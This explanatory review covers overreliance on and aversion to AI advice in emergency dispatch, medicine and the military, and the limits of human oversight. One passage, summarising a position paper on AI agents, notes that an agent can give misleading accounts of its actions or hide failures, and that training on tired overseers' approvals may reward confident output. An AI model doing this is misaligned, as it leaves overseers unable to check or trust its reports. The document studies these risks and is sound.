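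Some soldiers may not use AI advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets watch short films as if through the camera of a remote-controlled gun. In each film a stranger appeared near friendly troops, and the cadets decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels naming the objects on the screen, like those an AI would add to a camera feed. The labels were right in some films and wrong in others, and neither kind made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly.

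The cadets did make mistakes that a good label might have prevented. In one set of films, they did much worse when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. But they could see the object themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. A dispatcher, who cannot see the patient, has more reason to use advice. With only 81 cadets, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

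### Dispatchers and the alerts they did not act on

*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) analysed how dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns ambulances to medical emergencies. They tended to use it for simple events and to choose for themselves as events became more complex, which may be when its designers most want them to use it. The dispatchers may have been averse to the system's advice, or they may have known about something it had missed, such as a blocked road or a second patient. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the outcomes of the dispatchers' choices and the system's.

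The Copenhagen trial makes rejected advice easier to judge, because a national register later confirmed which patients had been in cardiac arrest. *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* reports an earlier test of the software on 108,607 recorded calls. The software detected 84.1% of arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers, and typically took 44 seconds, compared with their 54.

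In the trial, Blomberg and colleagues randomised whether dispatchers saw each alert. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when the alert appeared and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when the software hid it, a difference that could have been due to chance (*P* = .15). They were hardly any faster with the alert, recognising arrests an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared.

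Without alerts, dispatchers in the trial recognised 90.5% of arrests, compared with 77.5% across all calls, because the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged. If a caller's words are clear enough for the software to flag an arrest, they are probably clear to a dispatcher too.

This left little room for the alerts to improve recognition. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have been only 9.5 points better than 90.5%. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. They show that any benefit was much smaller than the software's accuracy had suggested, but not that the alerts were useless.

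The dispatchers still missed 22 cardiac arrests when a correct alert was on the screen. They may have distrusted the alert or been too busy with the caller to take it in, and the trial cannot distinguish these explanations. It also cannot show whether the dispatchers were averse to algorithms in particular, because no group received the same warning from a colleague. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

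### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly to alarms, or stop responding, after too many have turned out to be false or unimportant. Lee and colleagues name it as a risk for AI in emergency dispatch. They recommend setting a separate threshold for each kind of alert to balance missed cases against false alarms.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the emergency is rare. For half of the Copenhagen alerts to be real cardiac arrests, the software would have to wrongly flag less than 0.6% of non-arrest calls, down from 2.6%, without missing any more arrests.

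The number of alerts alone probably doesn't explain what happened in Copenhagen, because the software displayed only 2,581 of them in 16 months, or about five a day across the whole dispatch centre. Dispatchers are more likely to have learned that the alert was usually wrong than to have stopped noticing it, the way a nurse surrounded by beeping monitors might.

Following an alert can be worthwhile even if most alerts are wrong. If 18% of alerts are real, sending a full response to all of them is worthwhile when missing a cardiac arrest is at least 4.6 times as bad as sending an unnecessary response. But dispatchers already sent a full response to most of the calls that set off the software, so the value of the alerts depends on the calls where they would have changed the dispatcher's decision. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had received and followed every alert in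 the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent a full response to 1,519 more calls that did not concern one, or about 28 unnecessary responses for each extra arrest recognised.

Those responses would have increased the number of ambulances dispatched by only 2.7%. That increase might be acceptable in a city with ambulances to spare, since a patient in cardiac arrest can die within minutes. But if patients were already waiting for ambulances, some of the 1,519 responses would delay help for someone else.

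### One ambulance, several patients

Swedish dispatchers followed AI advice much more often, and it seems to have helped. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. In about half of them, chosen at random, an AI marked the patient it rated most at risk. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved the worst, or tied for worst.

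| Who chose the patient | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Random choice (estimate) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without AI | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with AI | 68.3% |
| The AI every time (estimate) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers who saw the AI's choice followed it 80.9% of the time. When they overruled it, their own choice was correct about 20 percentage points less often than the AI's, which lowered their overall accuracy by about four points. They may have had good reasons that vital signs do not reflect, such as a patient's severe pain, but by this measure they would have done better to overrule the AI less often.

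The AI also displayed its confidence, which could have helped dispatchers decide when to overrule it. It would have been right 78.5% of the time when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%). Spangler and colleagues estimate that letting the AI decide when its confidence was high, and the dispatchers when it was low, would have produced 71.8% correct decisions. This is no better than always following the AI, so the dispatchers' judgement added nothing measurable even when the AI's confidence was low.

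The trial's main result is fragile. It was barely statistically significant (*P* = .047), and Spangler and colleagues found that repeating the random procedure they used to fill in missing vital signs could make it significant or not. Lee and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias. Some dispatchers who were randomly assigned not to see the AI's advice may have rerun the comparison to get it, which would be roughly the opposite of algorithm aversion.

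Dispatchers might have treated the two tools differently because the tools required different things of them. The Copenhagen alert interrupted a call and was usually false. The Swedish dispatchers pressed a button to ask for advice, and following it required no extra ambulance, because one was going to one of the patients anyway. They also had more time. After comparing the patients, they typically took 202 seconds to send the ambulance without the AI and 96 with it. Nobody had judged these patients to need lights and sirens, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions under acute stress.

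### Putting both errors in one formula

The earlier formula for dispatchers counted only the decisions on which the person and the software disagreed. A more general one covers every decision between two options, one of which is right. Here *r* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and *w* is the share of its wrong advice that the person accepts. Giving the same answer as the AI for one's own reasons counts as accepting its advice. A person ends up right by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so their accuracy with the AI is

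*T* = *rc* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, and people accept 95% of its right advice and 75% of its wrong advice. In 1,000 decisions, the AI is right on 850, and people accept about 808 of those answers. It is wrong on the other 150, and they reject about 37 of those. They are therefore right about 845 times, so *T* is 0.845.

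With this advice, a stressed person who would be right 70% of the time alone gains 14.5 percentage points of accuracy, while a calm person who would be right 85% of the time loses half a point. Neither does better than the AI would by itself. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, *T* falls to 0.67, and even the stressed person does worse with the advice than without it.

Stress may also make people accept more of the wrong advice, as some of the experiments with deadlines suggest. The table shows what happens if *w* rises from 0.75 to 0.90 while *c* stays at 0.95:

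| AI's accuracy | *w* | Accuracy with AI | Change for someone right 85% of the time alone | Change for someone right 70% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.75 | 84.5% | −0.5 points | +14.5 points |
| 85% | 0.90 | 82.3% | −2.8 points | +12.3 points |
| 60% | 0.75 | 67.0% | −18.0 points | −3.0 points |
| 60% | 0.90 | 61.0% | −24.0 points | −9.0 points |

The extra overreliance lowers accuracy by only about two points with the more accurate AI, which gives little wrong advice to accept, and by six points with the less accurate one. The harm to calm people may be smaller than the table shows, since someone who is right 85% of the time alone would probably reject more wrong advice than someone who is right 70% of the time.

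Algorithm aversion mainly lowers *c*, though wariness usually lowers *w* as well. Suppose a warier person accepts only 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With the 85% AI, they would be right 77% of the time, 7.5 percentage points less than someone who accepts advice at the original rates. With the 60% AI, they would be right 72% of the time, five points more than that person. Telling staff to be sceptical could therefore improve decisions in a service with a poor AI and worsen them in one with a good AI.

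An AI's emotional neutrality affects this calculation through *r*. Suppose that stress lowers a person's accuracy from 85% to 70% and raises *w* to 0.90, while the AI remains right 85% of the time. Advice that lowered the person's accuracy by half a percentage point when they were calm now raises it by about 12 points. The person uses the advice less well, but it helps more because their own judgement has worsened further. Premises 1 and 4 of the case for AI advice can therefore both be partly true, because stress can impair the way people use advice and still leave them better off with it.

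This depends on *r* staying steady. Distress can reach an AI through its inputs, for example when a frightened caller garbles the facts. If that lowered the AI's accuracy to 75%, the stressed person's gain would shrink from about 12 points to about four. At 70%, they would do slightly better without advice.

The formula also gives the accuracy an AI needs before its advice helps at all. If *h* is the person's accuracy alone, and *c* and *w* add up to more than 1, the advice helps when

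*r* > (*h* + *w* − 1) / (*c* + *w* − 1).

The AI must be right about 71% of the time for the stressed person, with *w* at 0.90, and about 86% of the time for the calm person, with *w* at 0.75. An emergency service could estimate these quantities from its own records or a simulation, but they may change when it buys a better AI, because people tend to check an accurate system less.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the emergency is rare or one kind of error is much worse than the other. A dispatcher who never suspected a cardiac arrest would be right on more than 99% of Copenhagen's calls. A service should measure separately how often its staff recognise real arrests and how often they mistake other calls for arrests, then decide how many unnecessary responses it would accept to find one more arrest.

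### What hundreds of experiments found

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI against people or AI systems working alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses its results to distinguish augmentation, where a person does better with the AI than without it, from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. The meta-analysis found augmentation on average but no synergy.

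The same team has since built a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much larger set of results, including more on generative AI. The table gives the average differences in units of the typical spread of scores:

| People with AI compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the person or the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

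If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.53 means that a randomly chosen score from people with AI would be better than one from people without it about 65% of the time. A difference of −0.35 means that a score from people with AI would be better than one from either people alone or the AI alone, whichever performs better, about 40% of the time. The first 2026 figure is based on 1,955 comparisons and the second on 171, because most studies did not test the AI alone.

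According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found that combining people and AI tended to produce losses in decision-making tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. It also found that the combination usually outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The formula suggests why. People improve on the AI's accuracy only if the wrong advice they reject outweighs the right advice they reject:

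(1 − *r*)(1 − *w*) > *r*(1 − *c*).

As an AI becomes more accurate, people have fewer of its errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reject. If they accept 95% of its right advice and 75% of its wrong advice, they are more accurate than the AI only when it is right less than about 83% of the time. At those rates, the stressed person who is right 70% of the time alone would achieve synergy, doing better than either the person or the AI alone, with an AI that was right between about 64% and 83% of the time. The calm person who is right 85% of the time alone would not achieve synergy with any AI.

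Results vary widely around these averages. *AutoAnalysis* attributes about 93% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance, so a dispatch centre could do much better or worse than the average. The losses are also not inevitable. *Confirmation bias* notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023.

A service that will always keep a person in charge needs to know whether that person does better with the AI than without it, and the average result is encouraging. A service willing to let the AI decide also needs to know whether the person improves on the AI's decisions. In the Swedish trial the dispatchers apparently did not, but their patients were low-priority, and a mistake usually meant a longer wait. A service would have to be much surer that the AI was right before letting it decide cardiac arrest calls.

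## Can a human overseer catch the machine's errors in time?

A human overseer can catch a machine's error in time, but needs time to check, information that doesn't come from the machine, the skill to interpret it, the authority to act and a reason to doubt the machine. Emergencies and busy organisations tend to remove these conditions. Rules on human oversight usually provide the authority but are vaguer about the rest.

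An error can get through if any one of these five conditions is missing. If each were present nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would be present only 59% of the time. There is enough time if a person can notice, check and stop an error before it does harm. Information is independent if it could contradict the machine. A dispatcher who doubts an alert can get such information by asking the caller whether the patient is breathing, but not by looking at the alert again. Without a reason to doubt the machine, people may never use the other four. The nursing students who followed misleading predictions had vital signs on their screens that contradicted those predictions.

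### The officer who doubted the alarm

Early on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow when a siren went off. The satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert "highest". Petrov told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

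Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. His superiors had often told him that an American attack would be massive, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, but the monitors showed only five missiles. Radar operators told him they had detected nothing, although their radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have missed a real attack in its first minutes. He also says in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the alert looked suspiciously strong, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he wasn't sure that was possible.

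Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". The feeling may have been a quick summary of this evidence. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, nobody could have a trustworthy intuition about nuclear attacks, since nobody had practised on real ones. But Petrov was an engineer, so his intuition about faulty equipment could well have been trustworthy.

The low probability of a real attack was another reason to doubt the alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. An alarm would then be 100 times as likely to be false as real. If false alarms were also ten times as likely as real attacks to show only five missiles, the odds of a false alarm would rise to 1,000 to 1. Looking back, Petrov put the odds at only 50-50.

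He barely met some of the requirements for an effective overseer. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that each second of delay took time from the leadership. The decision was his, but protocol required him to base it on the computer's output, and the BBC describes what he did as a breach of his instructions. He was also frightened, and recalled that he couldn't move and felt as if he were sitting on a hot frying pan. Evidently he could still reason while afraid, and the computer was wrong despite having no fear.

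Petrov's case shows that a frightened person can overrule a machine's high-confidence warning. The case became famous because it ended well, so it doesn't show how often people do this. Petrov thought his colleagues, professional soldiers taught to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the safeguard depended on who was on duty that night.

### Patriot and Aegis

The United States Army's Patriot system and the Navy's Aegis, which the Vincennes carried, both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire without a human command, though a person can intervene. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services have used these similar systems.

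Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because crews have so little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. Critics said the training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher who concluded that such a system is "de facto a fully automated system" when its operators are poorly trained.

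The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but only about a minute to decide, according to a British military inquiry. Their battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace that might have contradicted what they saw on their screen. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

The Navy put more emphasis on human judgement. Several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, and told crews to get as many other units as possible to check. This gave sailors a reason to doubt the equipment and a source of independent information. But the safeguard was weakest when time was short, because the manual said that crews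 must then assume an aircraft was an enemy if they had no correct response.

The Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, in which the crew misread accurate radar data. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. Their comparison cannot show which approach kills fewer people by mistake, because it covers only a few accidents and the two services faced different threats. For example, a Patriot crew expecting ballistic missiles has more reason to automate than a ship's crew watching an airliner.

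In December 2024 another Aegis ship, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, fired on American jets while defending a carrier group from Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea. The ship mistook an F/A-18 for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to the Navy investigation described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that it fired two missiles at two jets in about a minute, hitting one and missing the other.

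A legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed that the supposed missile carried a friendly marking, and somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the battle watch captain then gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, about five times as long as the shooting took. People outside the cruiser had information that contradicted the mistake, whether it began with a person or a display.

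### The Chinese ship

An error can pass through several people before anyone learns that a machine made it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

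Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how the error spread. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to help write up this result in the standard format for intelligence reports. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation.

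This account is based on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but nobody can know how China would have reacted to a boarding.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials found the error. The label fits the analyst if they could have checked the manifest and didn't. It fits the officers planning the interception less well, because they probably didn't know they were relying on a machine. They saw what looked like a colleague's work in the usual format, so they had no particular reason to look for a chatbot's mistakes.

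Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always passed on claims without questioning the source. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI used at earlier stages of nuclear decisions could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Reserving the launch decision for a human does not correct that information.

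Still, people did catch this error. Preparing to board a ship takes much longer than firing a missile, which gave them time to check. It is unclear whether they followed a procedure or were lucky. Schuler notes that, according to CNN, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

### Targets in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, software that generated lists of possible targets in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that personnel often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. As Keating recounts, +972 described these personnel as a "rubber stamp" and reported that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

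The Israeli military disputes this. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Officers may not have followed those rules, so both sides could be partly right. Outsiders would need the approval records to tell how long the checks usually took.

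If the officers' account is accurate, the check could hardly have worked. Confirming that a target is a man can reveal that the software has marked a woman, but not that it has marked the wrong man. At an error rate of 10%, 1,000 names would include about 100 mistakes. One person could review all 1,000 in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 500 hours at half an hour each. +972's sources also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets. If so, some of the hurry would have been the organisation's choice, unlike the one-minute limit the Patriot crew faced.

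Keating also describes a bombing that killed more than 150 people, mostly children, at an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 Iran war. The likely cause was outdated data. The role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command system, is still in question. The school was one of about 1,000 targets that American forces struck that day.

The military missed a note identifying a strike's target as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Maven project, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the military had information that could have prevented the strike, but had let the skill needed to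 find and use it weaken.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending ambulances, police or firefighters, or triages emergency patients. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to Patriot or Lavender even in Europe.

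Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build in oversight measures where feasible, or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

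| What an overseer needs | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Time | No stated minimum |
| Independent information | No general requirement, though two people must usually verify a match from remote biometric identification |
| Skill | Competent, trained overseers |
| Authority | The power to disregard, reverse or stop |
| A reason to doubt | Knowledge of the system's limits and awareness of automation bias |

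The text leaves open whether an overseer must have a minimum amount of time, but a court might decide that a dispatcher with five seconds to question an alert cannot oversee it "effectively". Awareness of possible errors is also rather weak protection. In the flight and prescribing experiments, researchers told students that the automation could be wrong, and many still followed it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including dispatch and triage. They postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws already cover. A European dispatch centre can therefore adopt an AI system without yet having to meet Article 14.

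### Does an overseer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded, from the evidence on what people can do, that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any complaint about an algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The vendor and the agency escape blame, and the algorithm stays in use.

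Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system. For a dispatch centre, this would mean testing whether its own staff catch the software's errors, instead of assuming they will because they have an override button.

The American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that, besides catching errors, a human in the loop can justify a decision, protect the dignity of the person it affects or take responsibility for it. If a city refuses someone housing, that person may want an official who can hear an appeal, even if the official is no more accurate than the software. The AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

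This reply is stronger for slow decisions than for emergencies, because an appeal next month can still help a tenant but not a patient whose cardiac arrest goes unrecognised. The patient's relatives can still demand an inquiry, and the prospect of one may make a service more careful. For that to work, the service needs a record of what the software recommended and what the dispatcher knew, and a named person responsible for the decision.

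Blaming the overseer may also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A dispatcher who has a few seconds to respond to an unexplained alert could easily end up in that position. Holding someone accountable is fair only if they had a realistic chance to decide differently, which requires many of the same conditions as catching errors.

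### Losing the skill to take over

In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, yet rely on people to take over when the automation fails. By then the operators have had less practice, and the failure may be unusually hard to handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

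When errors are rare, an overseer also gets little practice at spotting them. If software gives a dispatcher 20 recommendations a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, the dispatcher will encounter an error about once every 50 shifts. Without feedback on how patients fared, the dispatcher may not recognise the error.

Air France Flight 447 is an example of a difficult takeover. Over the Atlantic in June 2009, ice caused the plane's speed readings to disagree, and the autopilot switched off. The crew's responses stalled the plane, and it crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. A stall warning had sounded, but Kahn and colleagues note that it was one of many alerts that together made the situation very hard to understand. After the crash, some people worried that protective automation had made pilots too dependent on it. The confusing alerts make it difficult to say how much lost skill contributed.

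In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments mostly well, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. These mental skills are closer to what an overseer needs than manual control is.

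More recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancer. A 2025 study followed four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The doctors were experienced, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the drop.

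A fall of six percentage points is large, but the study did not randomise exposure to AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second, so doctors may have been more hurried. The fall might also reflect attention more than skill, if doctors had got used to waiting for the software to highlight something. Either lost skill or reduced attention would be a problem for a hospital whose AI stops working, but practice would do more to restore skill than to break a habit of waiting.

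### AI agents and approval fatigue

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with limited direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person supervising an agent is often also its user, trying to finish a task while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, reasons and results faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

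In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who leave the thinking to an agent also get less practice at it, and beginners may never acquire the skill. An agent can make oversight harder by giving a misleading account of its actions or hiding a failure, because an overseer who reads only the agent's summary has no independent information to check it against.

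Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate systems. If tired overseers approve whatever is short, fluent and confident, training will favour such output, even if no developer intends it, and people will be even less likely to examine it. The approvals would also make the agent appear to be improving.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to overseeing agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that authorising an agent's actions and following its plan as it unfolds is much more demanding than assessing the documents a search engine returns. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and still require attention, which declines over long sessions.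 They also dispute the argument that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, saying that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require.

The argument is plausible but goes further than the evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites concerns writing and programming, including self-reports of lost concentration. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that a paramedic would miss a dangerous recommendation. Much of the evidence is also about using AI rather than supervising it. A supervisor who regularly does the task unaided might keep the skill.

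Emergency work may be more or less vulnerable than programming, depending on the job. A programmer can usually undo a bad change, but a dispatcher cannot undo a delay in sending help. However, a dispatcher who talks to every caller still practises part of the task, unlike someone approving an agent's decisions from a queue. Developers can also avoid the feedback loop by training dispatch software on patient outcomes instead of on whether dispatchers accepted its advice.

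## Which designs and training reduce overreliance?

Three measures have each reduced overreliance in some experiments: having people answer before they see the machine's advice, warning them when the advice is doubtful, and showing them the machine's failures during training. None has eliminated overreliance, and researchers have rarely tested these measures under time pressure. For a few emergencies that leave only seconds to respond, engineers let the machine act by itself, which suits some tasks much better than others.

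### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept the machine's answer. Users may have to commit to their own answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Someone who already has a view can compare the advice with that view instead of just adopting the advice.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was right 75% of the time. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

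| Support | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI advice with a simple explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI advice with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple explanation and 48% of the time with forcing. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing also made people reject some good advice. When the AI was right, people were right on about 72% of meals with the simple explanation and about 67% with forcing, as calculated from the table. People caught the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an employer might struggle to get staff to accept them.

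*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, lists forcing among the methods that help, but forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

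Answering before seeing the AI's advice may keep some of its benefit under time pressure. In the experiment with sick aliens, people working against the clock followed less of the faulty advice when they did this. But those who saw the advice immediately were faster and about as accurate overall, and a dispatcher on a cardiac arrest call may need that speed more than the protection against bad advice.

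*Bias in the Loop* found that people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to type in the correct value for each error they flagged. Rejecting an alert should therefore take no more work than accepting it.

### Doctors with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested forcing on 48 participants whose AI was getting steadily worse. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it.

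The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 90% in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. In the last block, they paired each recording with a picture of a different heartbeat as a further sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The others gave their own classification first, then saw the AI's and could change their answer. All participants worked at their own pace and could replay the recordings.

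Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first of four blocks to 58.3% in the last. Participants were less accurate than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the answer-first group had been before seeing the AI's advice. That group's unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so harder recordings do not explain the decline.

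Answering first did not protect participants. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, the answer-first group got 52.1% right and the other group got 64.6%. The answer-first group was therefore still agreeing with the AI nearly half the time. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but by a rough calculation, the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that answering first did not help than that it did harm.

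Participants seem to have doubted themselves as much as they doubted the AI. The answer-first group became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues report that confidence fell faster than trust in the AI, but by the last block both had dropped by just over a third of a point on five-point scales. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and only 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

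Deferring was reasonable for anyone who believed the 96% figure. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and the two make independent mistakes, the earlier formula gives a 96%-accurate AI an 86% chance of being right when they disagree. But they should disagree on only about two recordings in ten. In the last block, the same doctor would have disagreed with the AI on eight in ten. Software could have counted the answer-first group's disagreements and raised a warning. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice a failing system, because they can monitor many cases at once.

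Other research gives more support to answering before seeing the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when it came with an explanation. The heart-sound AI gave only a classification, so answering first may help mainly when an AI gives persuasive reasons. Time pressure cannot explain why answering first failed in the heart-sound trial, and a deadline would probably have made errors harder to catch.

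### Explanations

An explanation is meant to help people spot bad advice by showing them the faulty reason behind it. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, according to *AI Watchdog*. A dispatcher could quickly check an alert that quoted the caller saying "he's making a snoring noise", but not one that listed the statistical weights of 40 words.

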